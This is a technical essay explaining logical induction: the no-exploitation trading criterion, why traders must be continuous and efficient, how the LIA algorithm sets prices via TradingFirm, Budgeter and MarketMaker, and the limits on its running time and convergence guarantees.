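Write W(T_1 + … + T_n) for the trader's net worth after n days in world W, including all the cash it has spent and received. The trader exploits the prices if the set of values

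{ W(T_1 + … + T_n) : n is any day, and W is any world plausible on day n }

is bounded below but not above. Bounded below means that there is some fixed sum, perhaps a large one, that the trader could never plausibly have lost more than. Not bounded above means that for any sum you name, there is a day and a plausible world in which the trader has made more.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Let t be the day on which the deductive process releases the sentence. Until then, the shares are worthless in some plausible worlds, so by day t − 1 the trader may have lost (t − 1)/2 dollars. From day t onwards, each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, and the trader's net worth on day n is n/2 dollars. If t is 100, the worst plausible loss is $49.50, on day 99. By day 1,000 the trader is up $500 in every plausible world. The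 trader exploits the prices because its gains grow without limit while its plausible losses are bounded.

The trader who buys "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day exploits the reasoner only because a proof eventually rules out the worlds where it loses money. If the reasoner prices "PA is consistent" at 50 cents forever, the trader can buy a share of that every day too, and in some plausible worlds its gains are unlimited. But PA never proves the sentence (assuming PA is consistent), so in other plausible worlds the trader keeps losing 50 cents a day. Because those losses are also unlimited, the trader isn't exploiting the reasoner, and the reasoner can keep its price at 50 cents.

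A trader's gains only have to be plausible, though. Suppose the price of "PA is consistent" starts at 50 cents and halves every day, and a trader buys one share each day. After n days, the trader has n shares and has spent less than a dollar. There is always a plausible world where the shares pay out, so the trader exploits the prices even if no one ever proves the sentence. A reasoner therefore can't lower its probability for an independent sentence this quickly.

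A trader can also profit from the relation between two sentences when neither is ever decided. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents each and 10 shares of B at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. While a world in which both are false is still plausible, the trader may have lost the whole $5. Once the deductive process releases "A or B", at least one set of 10 shares is worth $10 in every plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead, and $15 ahead in worlds where both are true. If it can keep buying at these prices, it exploits them. The prices are wrong because they add up to only 50 cents, although at least one of the sentences must be true.

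The limit on losses also matters for a trader that makes a profit on every deal. Suppose the price of some undecided sentence swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader buys 10 shares at 40 cents and sells them at 60, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. It makes $2, then $20, then $200. But it is plausibly down $38 while it holds the 100 shares, and $378 while it holds the 1,000. These losses grow without limit, so the trader doesn't exploit the prices. A trader that never holds more than one share makes only 20 cents per swing, but its profits still grow without limit and it never risks more than 40 cents, so it does exploit the prices. A logical inductor's prices therefore can't swing like this forever.

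### Why traders must react gradually

Traders may use only continuous formulas, so a small enough change in the prices produces only a small change in the order. A trader can't, for example, suddenly switch from buying to selling when the price rises from 49.99 cents to 50.

This restriction is needed because some sentences are about their own prices. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If the reasoner sets the price below 50 cents, χ is true and buyers gain more than 50 cents a share. Otherwise, χ is false and sellers gain at least 50 cents a share. So a trader who buys one share in the first case and sells one in the second profits at every possible price. The trader could wait for the deductive process to settle χ, then repeat this indefinitely with the sentences for later days. It would never have more than 50 cents at risk, and would exploit every computable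 sequence of prices. If we allowed such traders, there would be no logical inductors.

A continuous trader can only approximate this strategy. For example, it can buy

min(1, max(−1, 100 × (0.5 − p)))

shares, where p is the price of χ. It buys a full share at 49 cents or less, a tenth of a share at 49.9 cents, nothing at 50 cents, and sells a full share at 51 cents or more. The reasoner can now set the price at exactly 50 cents. χ is then false and overpriced, but the trader doesn't sell any. In general, if a continuous strategy buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

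Garrabrant and colleagues interpret this as letting traders see prices only to finite precision. They prove that if there is a sentence like χ for each day n, a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n tends to 50 cents. If the sentences say "below 80 cents" instead, the price tends to 80 cents. The price ends up so close to the threshold that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side it will fall on.

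### A weaker Dutch book test

Hacking weakened de Finetti's Dutch book test by excusing losses the bettor couldn't have foreseen. Logical induction instead puts two restrictions on the bookie.

Logical induction only requires a reasoner to avoid being exploited by traders that choose their day-n trades in time polynomial in n. A program can compute the first n digits of π within that limit. So if the reasoner prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 10 cents on day n forever, such a trader can work out which of these claims are true and buy only those. The reasoner therefore has to price them more accurately. But no known method finds the digit at position 10^n in time polynomial in n. If none exists, 10 cents is safe for claims about those digits, even though a trader with more time could profit from that price.

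Second, the bookie has to win without limit while risking only a limited amount. Winning 90 cents on one digit isn't enough, nor is any other finite sum. A reasoner could price "1+1=2" at 50 cents for a billion days and then raise it to a dollar without being exploited, because the profit of a trader who bought a share every day would stop at half a billion dollars.

This partly answers the man who was 97% sure that a remote digit was a 7. Like Hacking's policy, logical induction allows him to do this once. But suppose he does the same on every day n for the digit at position 10^n. A trader can sell him a share at 97 cents, wait until the digit is known, and then sell him another. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, the trader makes an average of 87 cents a share without calculating any digits in advance. So the criterion rules out 97% as a policy, which Hacking's didn't. But it doesn't rule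 out 97% for any particular digit, and the same limitation applies when someone wants a probability for one conjecture.

Logical induction's criterion applies only to an infinite sequence of prices, so no finite record of a reasoner's prices can show whether the reasoner meets it. Betting can still test a single set of prices. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), for instance, measures how incoherent a language model's probabilities are over a finite set of statements whose logical relations are known. The measure is the largest profit that bets of total size at most 1 can guarantee in every world, and some versions allow only restricted classes of traders.

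### Faster and slower traders

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, says the choice of polynomial time is "not crucial to the definition". But there has to be some limit, and the sentence χ shows why.

Suppose a trader has enough time to compute today's price of χ before placing its order. It then knows whether χ is true, and it buys one share if χ is true and sells one if χ is false. The order is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the prices, so it satisfies the continuity rule. The trader makes at least 50 cents and can repeat this forever with one bet open at a time.

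It follows that no computable prices can avoid exploitation by traders with unlimited time. It also follows that a logical inductor over PA can't compute its prices in time polynomial in n, because an efficient trader could then compute them too. This limits any answer to the objection about running time, since a cleverer program might be much faster than the one in the 2016 paper, but no program that meets this criterion can run in polynomial time.

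Garrabrant and colleagues say that a stricter limit on the traders would produce "dumber" inductors with better running times. We could, for example, allow only traders whose strategies take at most about n² steps, or time proportional to n. The reasoner would be safe only against these simpler strategies, so it would need to pick up fewer patterns, and some of the properties proved for polynomial time would fail. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time largely for convenience. For instance, a polynomial-time program that runs another one as a subroutine a polynomial number of times still takes polynomial time.

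A reasoner has to know more when the traders it must withstand are allowed more running time. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* considers traders that may take time polynomial in f(n), where f can grow much faster than n. Prices that withstand all of these traders still form a logical inductor, because they also withstand the efficient ones. But if a program can work out the truth of the nth sentence in a sequence within f(n) steps, the price of that sentence on day n must get close to 0 or 1 as n grows. With f(n) = 10^n and a little more time for overheads, this would include claims about the digit of π at position 10^n.

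Two logical inductors over PA can therefore disagree forever about the sentences they assign probabilities to on day n. One can assign 10% to each of those digits, while the other correctly assigns almost 0 or almost 1. Both meet the criterion, so the criterion doesn't determine what the probability of an undecided statement should be at any given time.

We can't settle the disagreement by averaging either, because the average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor, as the post shows. Suppose the first prices each of a sequence of hard claims at 50 cents, and the second prices the true ones near a dollar and the false ones near zero. The average is about 75 cents for a true claim and 25 cents for a false one. An efficient trader can't work out for itself which claims are true, but it can tell from the average price, so it can buy the true claims at about 75 cents when each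 is certain to pay a dollar.

Part of the difference between the classes comes from how we number the days. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* takes an ordinary logical inductor, keeps its prices only on days 2^(2^n) (4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 billion and so on), and renumbers those days. If the deductive process is sampled on the same days, the resulting sequence withstands traders that take exponential time, even though the reasoner itself is unchanged. Any strategy that takes exponential time in n takes at most polynomial time in 2^(2^n), so an ordinary efficient trader could have carried it out.

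### Some program does it

The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that for every deductive process, some computable sequence of prices meets the criterion and so is a logical inductor over that process. This isn't obvious, because the reasoner has to withstand all of the infinitely many efficient traders, including those that look for mistakes nobody has thought of. They prove the theorem with an algorithm, LIA, which sets each day's prices so that a weighted combination of traders can gain almost nothing.

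The theorem covers PA, the axioms of set theory, and any other theory whose axioms a program can list. It also covers inconsistent theories, but only trivially. Once the deductive process has produced a contradictory set of statements, no world is plausible, so there are no more plausible gains to count. No trader therefore exploits any prices, and every computable sequence of prices qualifies as a logical inductor. The useful guarantees all assume that the theory is consistent.

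Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen requirements but built only two into the definition of logical induction: a program can compute the probabilities, and nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice. They then prove that ten others follow, including coherence in the limit and agreement with observed frequencies. This is the best argument for the definition, since earlier researchers had to design their schemes for these properties separately. De Finetti argued for the ordinary rules of probability in the same way.

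The criterion has hardly changed since 2016. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) states it as the requirement that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit from the prices. He introduces it while discussing programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. One such program cooperates only if it finds a proof, of at most k symbols, that its opponent will cooperate. The search either succeeds or fails. While it is still running, a logical inductor would also give the program a probability that the opponent will cooperate.

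## How does the algorithm set its probabilities, and how long does it take?

LIA sets each day's prices by simulating a market. Garrabrant and colleagues build LIA from three subroutines. TradingFirm combines a growing list of traders into one large trader, Budgeter limits how much each trader on the list can lose, and MarketMaker finds prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

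### TradingFirm

TradingFirm needs a list that includes every efficiently computable trader. No program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial. For an entry that pairs a program M with the polynomial n³, TradingFirm runs M for at most n³ steps on day n. If M prints a valid strategy in that time, the trader uses it. Otherwise, the trader does nothing that day. The resulting list includes every efficiently computable trader, along with many that never trade.

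Trader k joins on day k, so on day n the firm has n traders. The firm keeps a copy of each trader for every budget of b dollars (b = 1, 2, 3 and so on) and multiplies that copy's orders by a weight of 2^(−k−b). If it simply added up the traders' orders, one reckless trader could lose more than all the sensible ones make. Trader 1 has a weight of 1/4 with a budget of $1 and 1/8 with a budget of $2. The weights of all trader 1's copies add up to 1/2, and those of trader 2's copies add up to 1/4.

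There are infinitely many copies, but the firm can add up their orders in finite time. It uses a trader's formulas to calculate an upper limit on how much that trader could have lost so far. Budgets above this limit make no difference, so the firm treats all copies with larger budgets as one.

### Budgeter

Budgeter shrinks a trader's orders so that the trader never plausibly loses more than its budget. Suppose the budget is $1, and in some plausible world the trader is already down 40 cents, which leaves it with 60 cents. If today's order would lose $1.20 in that world, Budgeter halves the order. In general, it calculates

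1 / max(1, today's loss / money left)

for every plausible world, and multiplies the order by the smallest result. A trader that can afford its worst plausible loss trades as if Budgeter weren't there.

Budgeter also tracks what the trader would have lost at full size. Once that loss reaches the budget in some plausible world, the copy stops trading for good, even if its bets later turn out well. Copies with larger budgets keep trading.

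### MarketMaker

MarketMaker receives the firm's combined order as a formula, which gives the number of shares the firm would buy at any prices. Take a market with one sentence on day 2. If p is the price, trader 1 buys 0.9 − p shares and trader 2 buys 0.3 − p, and neither is close to its budget. The firm's order is

1/2 × (0.9 − p) + 1/4 × (0.3 − p) = 0.525 − 0.75p,

which is zero when p = 0.7. This is the average of 0.9 and 0.3, with trader 1 counting twice as much.

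At 70 cents, trader 1 buys 0.2 shares and trader 2 sells 0.4. After weighting, both amounts are 0.1 shares. If the deductive process later proves the sentence, trader 1 gains 3 cents and trader 2 loses 3 cents. If it disproves the sentence, trader 1 loses 7 cents and trader 2 gains 7 cents. The firm breaks even in both cases.

When only one sentence is traded, a suitable price always exists. If the firm buys at some prices and sells at others, there is a price in between at which it does neither, because its trades vary continuously with the price. If it buys at every price, MarketMaker can charge $1, and the firm can't gain because the share pays at most $1. If it sells at every price, MarketMaker can set the price at $0, and the firm can't gain because the share never pays less than $0.

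With several sentences, the order for one may depend on the price of another, so correcting the prices one at a time can go in a circle. Suppose the firm orders q − p shares of A and 1 − p − q shares of B, where p is the price of A and q is the price of B. If MarketMaker starts with both prices at $0 and corrects B first, it raises B to $1 to make the order for B zero. It then has to raise A to $1 to make the order for A zero, lower B to $0, and lower A to $0, which returns both prices to where they started. But if both prices are 50 cents, the firm orders nothing.

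Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices exist however many sentences there are. A set of prices for m sentences is a point in an m-dimensional cube, and the theorem says that any continuous function from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Garrabrant and colleagues apply it to this rule for adjusting each price:

new price = old price + number of shares ordered, cut off at 0 and 1.

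They admit that adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but the rule is continuous, because traders may use only continuous formulas. So some set of prices stays the same when the rule is applied to all of them at once. For each sentence, there are then three possibilities:

- The firm orders no shares.
- The firm buys, and the price is already $1.
- The firm sells, and the price is already 0.

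The firm can't gain from any of these, in any world at all. MarketMaker doesn't even require the world to be plausible.

The exact prices may not be fractions. For example, a firm that buys 0.5 − p² shares orders nothing only when p is the square root of 0.5, which is irrational. MarketMaker therefore accepts any fractional prices at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. It tries every set of fractions in turn until one passes this test. The search always ends, because all prices close enough to the exact ones pass.

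MarketMaker prices only the sentences the firm trades in. Every other sentence gets a placeholder value of 0 that day, including Goldbach's conjecture if none of the first n traders bets on it.

### Why no trader exploits the prices

The firm gains at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and so on, so its total gains never reach $1. Its copy of trader k with budget b loses at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars after weighting, so together the copies lose at most $2.

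Now suppose trader k never plausibly loses as much as b dollars after it joins. Budgeter leaves its copy with that budget alone, so the firm makes 2^(−k−b) times whatever the trader makes, minus at most $2 from everyone else. Since the firm makes less than $1, the trader makes less than

3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

For trader 10 with a budget of $5, the limit on gains is $98,304. The limit is huge for traders far down the list, but always finite. The trades a trader would have made before joining add only a fixed amount. So no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited gains with limited losses, which is what the criterion requires.

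### How a proof changes a price

Proofs affect the prices through Budgeter, because they change which losses are plausible. A trader's strategy can also depend on what the deductive process has proved. MarketMaker itself doesn't use the proofs directly.

Suppose the process proves the sentence in the one-sentence market on day 3, and the two traders keep the same strategies. Trader 1 now gains in every plausible world, so its budget no longer matters. At a price of 70 cents, trader 2 loses 12 cents a day when trading at full size. On its ninth day of trading, its copy with a budget of $1 runs out of money. The remaining copies have a combined weight of 1/8, and the price rises to 78 cents. When the copy with $2 runs out too, the price rises to about 83 cents. As trader 2 keeps losing, the price approaches 90 cents.

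The price gets no higher until another trader offers more. A trader that buys at 95 cents will eventually join, and trader 1 will then lose money by selling to it. The price of a proved sentence tends to $1 because the traders that bet against it run out of money, and there is always a later trader that will pay a little more.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer had used continuity in a similar way in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005). In each round, a sceptic announces how much he would bet for or against the next event at every possible probability, and his bets must change continuously with the probability. The forecaster then chooses a probability at which the sceptic bets nothing, or chooses 0 or 1 if there is no such probability, so the sceptic never makes money. Suppose the sceptic's strategy would make him rich if, for example, events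 with a forecast of 70% happened only half the time. Since he doesn't get rich, the forecasts can't have that fault.

Vovk and colleagues' forecaster handles one event at a time and is given the result before the next round. MarketMaker has to price many sentences together, some of which may never have a result. That is why LIA needs Brouwer's theorem and a budget that accounts for all the plausible worlds.

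Garrabrant and colleagues credit the idea of a market that learns to Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock (2012). Traders in the 2012 model bet by the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth of a trader's wealth. The market price is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Once the outcome is known, each trader's share of the total wealth changes as a probability would under Bayes' theorem. For example, if two traders have equal wealth and give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the price is 0.6. If the event happens, the first trader's wealth is multiplied by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and the second's by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The first trader now has three quarters of the money, so if the beliefs stay the same, the next price is 0.75.

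Garrabrant and colleagues describe their results as extending this idea to every sentence of a formal language. LIA's traders can profit from inconsistent prices without beliefs about what is true.

### Where the time goes

Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time for LIA. They call the running time "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which TradingFirm lists traders and MarketMaker lists fractions. The order also affects the prices. On day 2, the firm may gain up to 25 cents, so in the one-sentence market any price above about 25 cents passes. A search that tries 0, then 1, then 1/2 would stop at 1 (100 cents). By day 10, the firm may gain only about a tenth of a cent. If the same two traders were still the only ones in the market and were within their budgets, the price would have to be between about 69.6 and 70.2 cents.

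Proof enumeration is the most notorious source of long running times, but it is the easiest to avoid. The standard deductive process takes exponential time, but LIA works with any deductive process. A faster one could spend n steps a day on the same enumeration and release whatever it found. It could also read theorems from a curated database of machine-checked proofs, which is one of the examples Garrabrant and colleagues give. The deductive process would then finish each day's work quickly, though a given theorem might not come out until much later.

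The definition permits a deductive process that never looks for proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues count the axioms of logic among the axioms of PA, so every proof consists of axioms and steps from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". Every plausible world already obeys those steps. If the process simply lists the axioms one by one, "1+1=2" becomes true in every plausible world once the axioms in its proof have been listed. So LIA doesn't have to enumerate proofs, but with this process Budgeter has to work out by brute force what follows from the axioms.

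If a trader has dealt in m sentences, there are up to 2^m combinations of true and false for them, and Budgeter considers each plausible one. A trader that buys one new sentence a day has up to 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations by day 100. To check whether a combination is plausible, Budgeter also tries every way of making the atomic sentences in the released statements true or false. (A sentence that begins with "there is" counts as atomic here, and one that begins with "for every" counts as the negation of an atomic sentence, because it means that there is no exception.) Because today's losses depend on prices that MarketMaker hasn't set yet, Budgeter has to write the shrunken order as a formula with a term for each plausible combination.

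A cleverer search could avoid much of this work in practice. But in the worst case, checking whether a trader could plausibly lose a given amount is at least as hard as checking whether a list of sentences built from "and", "or" and "not" is consistent, which is NP-complete. Budgeter can't avoid the problem by ignoring logic. If it treated φ and "not not φ" as unrelated, a trader that bought one and sold the other would seem to risk losing both bets. Budgeter would soon shut that trader down, and nothing would force the two prices together.

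The number of copies also adds to the running time. A program can write an n-digit number in about n steps, so a trader's possible losses can reach 10^n dollars, and TradingFirm makes a copy of the trader for every whole-dollar budget up to the limit it calculates. If it used only budgets of $1, $2, $4, $8 and so on, it would need about 3.3n copies to cover losses of 10^n dollars. The proof would still work as long as the weights fell fast enough to keep the total possible loss finite.

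MarketMaker's search grows even faster. Suppose the firm trades in 20 sentences and MarketMaker tries only prices in whole cents, which gives 101 possible prices for each sentence. There are then 101^20, or about 10^40, sets of prices. A machine that checked 10^18 sets a second would need about 400 trillion years to check them all.

Garrabrant and colleagues also have MarketMaker check each set of prices against every combination of true and false, about a million for 20 sentences. This is unnecessary because MarketMaker allows impossible worlds as well as possible ones, so it can calculate the firm's best result for each sentence separately and add up the 20 numbers.

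The permitted gain halves every day, so on day 50 it is less than 10^(−15) dollars, and MarketMaker may need prices correct to about 15 decimal places. The proof only requires the firm's total gains to stay below some limit, so the permitted gain could shrink more slowly. A permitted gain of 1/n² dollars on day n would keep the total below $1.65 and still allow 0.04 cents on day 50.

With only one sentence, MarketMaker could find the price by repeatedly halving the range, which takes ten steps to get within a tenth of a cent. It could do the same for 20 sentences in about 200 steps if each order depended only on the price of the sentence it was for. But the prices of related sentences can't be made to agree unless some traders compare them, and the search is hard because those traders' orders depend on several prices at once.

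### Can anything find the prices quickly?

Better methods than brute force have existed since the 1960s, when the economist Herbert Scarf published an algorithm for finding approximate fixed points. But in 1989 Michael Hirsch, Christos Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis proved that any algorithm that relies only on a function's values at chosen points must, for some functions, evaluate exponentially many points.

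MarketMaker has more information, because it can use the formula for the firm's order. But finding approximate fixed points still seems to be hard with the formula. Papadimitriou and later researchers showed that the problem is complete for a class called PPAD, as 3-SAT is for NP.

A typical PPAD problem is like a search through an enormous maze of one-way passages, in which every room has at most one way in and one way out. A short program can tell you which rooms connect to any given room. You start in a room with a way out but no way in, and have to find another room that has only one of the two. There must be one, because the path from your room can't loop back on itself and the maze is finite. But if the maze has 2^100 rooms, following the path could take far too long. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for problems like this or has proved that none exists, though there is one if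 P equals NP.

The result applies to MarketMaker's task in general. Let f be any continuous function that takes a set of prices and gives another set. Suppose that for each sentence, the firm buys d shares if f's price is d higher than the current price, and sells d shares if it is d lower. When the firm buys, the current price is at most 1 − d, because f's price is at most $1. Each share therefore gains at least d if the sentence is true, and the firm gains at least d² on that sentence. When the firm sells, it gains at least d² if the sentence is false.

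MarketMaker keeps the firm's gain to at most 2^(−n) in every world, so d can be at most 2^(−n/2) for any sentence. The prices it finds are therefore an approximate fixed point of f. A MarketMaker that could handle every possible order in polynomial time would solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. Allowing the firm a larger gain probably wouldn't help, because Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2015 that closely related problems remain PPAD-complete even with a fixed margin of error.

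These results are about the worst case, but LIA only has to handle one particular sequence of orders, which depends on how TradingFirm lists its traders. The PPAD result doesn't rule out that those orders are all easy, or that a clever choice of list would make them easy. LIA can't run in polynomial time over PA in any case, because an efficient trader could then compute its prices in advance. But it might still run much faster than it would by trying 10^40 sets of prices.

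### A version that runs

The simplest way to save time is to use fewer or weaker traders. Garrabrant and colleagues' construction also works for weaker traders, because it requires only a way to list traders and a way to list provable sentences. Someone could write a short list of traders by hand, and the same argument would show that none of them exploits the prices.

Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* takes a similar approach. It is a small implementation of LIA that accompanies a guide for software engineers, and its author says he "prioritized simplicity over efficiency". The user supplies the traders, so the program doesn't have to list every efficiently computable one. For each update, the user gives the program a sentence to treat as true and a trader to guard against, and the program returns a list of prices.

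The example on the package's page runs two updates and prices at most three sentences. After the first update, "the sky is blue" has a price of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has a price of 0, although the first sentence implies the second. After the second update, the prices are reversed, which is consistent. The first result isn't necessarily a bug, because LIA allows the firm to gain up to 50 cents on day 1 and the criterion doesn't restrict any single day's prices.

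The Python version treats "The sky is blue" as a label and uses only the rules for combining sentences with "and", "or" and "not". LIA would treat arithmetic the same way. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its input as a series of statements like "#92305 or #19666 is true", where each number stands for an atomic sentence. To get a useful price for Goldbach's conjecture from the Python version, the user would have to supply the axioms of PA as observations and write traders that use some facts about primes.

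## Do the guarantees reach a given conjecture in usable time?

The standing objection to these schemes combines three claims: enumerating proofs takes exponential time, LIA is infeasible, and a method can meet the logical induction criterion and still give a chosen conjecture an absurd probability on any date you name. The third is the most serious because it concerns the criterion itself, so a faster program would not answer it.

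### Waiting for proofs

Enumerating every string does take exponential time. How much this matters depends on what a scheme does with statements it has not yet decided. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)*, an unfinished reader's guide to the 2016 paper, describes a minimal scheme that enumerates proofs and gives proved statements probability 1, disproved ones 0, and everything else 1/2. The scheme is computable but useless for conjectures. It would leave Goldbach's conjecture at 1/2 until someone settled it, so the exponential running time is a decisive objection to this scheme.

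Logical induction is supposed to solve the problem of slow proof search. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, wrote in a comment under Aaronson's post that deduction is slow, and that sometimes the quickest way to predict a program's output by deduction is to simulate every step of the program inside the formal system. A reasoner who needs an opinion sooner has to get it some other way. A logical inductor eventually does. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, however long the proofs are.

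Slow proofs are still a handicap, because many traders make money only when a proof arrives. The trader used to prove this result never has more than one share's worth of bets open. If theorems sell for 10 cents too little and each proof takes a thousand days, it makes 10 cents every thousand days. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a cleverer trader could profit faster, but one that relies on proofs to settle its bets still has to wait for them.

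### LIA and its possible successors

Garrabrant and colleagues, who invented LIA, write that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". Arbital describes LIA as an algorithm for a hypothetical computer with unlimited memory and time, "not your laptop". Finding one day's prices for 20 sentences by brute force could take far longer than the age of the universe.

LIA is only one program that meets the criterion, however, and Garrabrant and colleagues designed it to make the proofs clear rather than to run fast. Faster logical inductors may exist. None can run in polynomial time over PA, but one could still be much faster than LIA, which tries every set of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest giving up the full criterion, writing a collection of very fast traders for a limited field, and looking for roughly stable prices by gradient descent, which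 repeatedly adjusts the prices in whichever direction reduces the error. In 2016 they called it an untested empirical question whether this method would learn to respect logical patterns.

So LIA is infeasible, but we can't infer from this how fast the best logical inductor could be. The remaining claim would matter even if each day's computation took no time.

### From a sequence to a single statement

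A conjecture is one sentence, but the guarantees concern infinite sequences of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues connect the two by placing the sentence in many sequences. For example, the claim that a certain program outputs 17 on input 32 belongs to both the sequence "the program outputs 17 on input n" and the sequence "the program outputs n on input 32". A logical inductor learns the patterns in each, so its probability for the claim should become reasonable, they hope before it has the resources to run the program on input 32.

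For a sequence of theorems, the guarantee is that for every margin of error there is some day N after which the price of the nth theorem on day n stays within that margin of $1, but it puts no limit on how large N can be. If a pattern takes hold only from day 1,000, the guarantee doesn't cover the price of the 32nd sentence on day 32. That price will improve later, but nobody can say when.

### Ruining the first billion days

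Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two sequences of prices differ on only finitely many days, then one is a logical inductor if and only if the other is. They call this closure under finite perturbations. In their example, a logical inductor remains one after every price on day 23 is set to zero.

To see why, suppose we alter the prices on the first 1,000 days, and some trader exploits the original prices. We can build a second trader that places the same orders against the altered prices. Its program stores the original prices for those 1,000 days and puts them into the first trader's formulas in place of the altered ones. This is necessary because the formulas may refer to prices from earlier days. For example, the first trader might buy a number of shares each day equal to the price of φ on day 1.

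From day 1,001 onwards, both traders place the same orders at the same prices. Before that, their results differ by a fixed amount, which is at most $1,000 if they trade no more than one share a day. Subtracting $1,000 leaves unlimited gains unlimited and limited losses limited, so the second trader exploits the altered prices. The same argument works in the other direction.

The theorem requires both versions to use the same deductive process, and the altered prices must be computable fractions from 0 to 1. Any finite number of days can be altered, and every price on those days can change. The proof also requires both versions to give only finitely many sentences a price above zero on each altered day, a condition that the published statement omits. Otherwise the second trader's list of prices would be infinite.

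Without this condition, the theorem can fail. For each day n from 2 onwards, let χ_n be the sentence "LIA's price for χ_n on day n is below 50 cents". A program can find out whether χ_n is true by running LIA. Suppose only LIA's prices for day 1 are changed, so that each true χ_n costs $1 and each false one costs nothing. On day n, a trader can look up the day-1 price p of χ_n and order 2p − 1 shares, buying one share if χ_n is true and selling one if it is false. The trader makes at least 50 cents each time, and if it waits for each bet to be settled before placing the next, it exploits the prices. The changed prices are therefore not a logical inductor, even though they differ from LIA's on only one day, because the day-1 prices reveal whether each of infinitely many sentences is true.

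LIA gives only finitely many sentences a nonzero price on any day, so ordinary tampering with its prices does no such damage. If someone runs LIA for a billion days and replaces its price for Goldbach's conjecture with 3 cents on every one of them, the result is still a logical inductor. So no theorem derived from the criterion alone can guarantee anything about the price of a specific conjecture on a specific day.

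Many respectable standards have the same weakness. A method for estimating how often a coin lands heads could answer "7%" for the first billion tosses, give the observed frequency after that, and still converge to the right answer. Convergence is worth requiring, but a good method must do more than converge. Similarly, someone who needs a probability for a conjecture by a deadline would have to study a particular program, such as LIA, and show that it does well early on. Statisticians can calculate how many coin tosses are enough for a good estimate, but logical inductors allow no general calculation of that kind.

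### No timetable for theorems

If PA proves a sentence φ, a logical inductor's price for φ tends to $1, so there is a day after which the price stays above 95 cents, and a day after which it stays above 99. We might hope for a program f that calculates such days in advance: if φ is a theorem, its price is above 1 − ε on every day after day f(φ, ε).

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no such program exists for any logical inductor over PA. Suppose there were one. We could then take any sentence φ and run two searches side by side:

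- The proof search looks for a proof of φ in PA.
- The price search looks for a whole number b and a day n, later than day f(φ, 1/b), on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b.

If φ is a theorem, the proof search will succeed. The price search can't, because f guarantees that there is no such day.

If φ is not a theorem, the proof search runs forever. But Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor's price for a sentence that PA doesn't prove always has a limit below $1. If the limit is 90 cents and b = 20, then from some day onwards the price stays below 1 − 1/20, or 95 cents. Some of those days come after day f(φ, 1/20), so the price search will succeed.

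Whichever search succeeds shows whether PA proves φ. No program can decide this for every sentence, so f can't be computable. The argument applies to every logical inductor over PA, so a better algorithm wouldn't help.

No program can calculate N for every efficiently computable sequence and every margin either. The sequence that repeats φ forever is efficiently computable, so such a program would also calculate f.

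This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the uncomputable waiting times come from arithmetic, not from the market. The proof uses only three facts: a program computes the prices, the prices of theorems tend to $1, and the prices of other sentences don't. Arbital's lazy scheme and Demski's both have these properties, and any scheme that eventually separates the theorems from everything else will have uncomputable waiting times.

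The result also concerns all theorems together. The wait for a single theorem is finite and may be short. If Goldbach's conjecture has a short proof, LIA's price for it might rise quickly. Mercier and colleagues' complaint about limits still applies, though, because someone watching the price has no general way to tell whether it is close to its limit.

### The handicap of a small starting weight

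The way LIA weights traders can also slow its learning. It gives the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b). For trader 100 with a budget of $1, that is 2^(−101), or about 4 × 10^(−31).

Suppose trader 100 has found a sequence of theorems that all sell for 50 cents. Trader 1 buys whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells whenever it is above. After weighting, the budgets of trader 1's copies add up to $1, while trader 100's copy has 4 × 10^(−31) dollars, so trader 100 hardly moves the price.

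Trader 100 can build up its money by staking nearly all of it on one theorem, waiting for the proof, and then doing the same with another. Each proof roughly doubles its money, and it needs about 101 doublings to match trader 1. If it bought only one share at a time, it would need about 5 × 10^30 proofs.

The doublings can't come faster than the proofs. Suppose the proof of the nth theorem arrives on day 2^n. Trader 100 joins on day 100, so it can start with the seventh theorem, whose proof arrives on day 128. It wins once per theorem from then on, so its 101st win comes with the proof of the 107th theorem, on day 2^107, or about day 1.6 × 10^32.

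A small weight limits a trader's influence only when heavier traders disagree with it. Suppose trader 100 is the only trader in some sentence, and it buys 0.9 − p shares at price p. On day 100, the weights of all its copies add up to 2^(−100), and MarketMaker lets the firm gain up to 2^(−100) dollars, so any price is allowed. But the permitted gain halves every day, so by day 110 the price must be between about 89.1 and 90.1 cents. A trader that specializes in sentences nobody else trades can therefore set their prices within days of joining.

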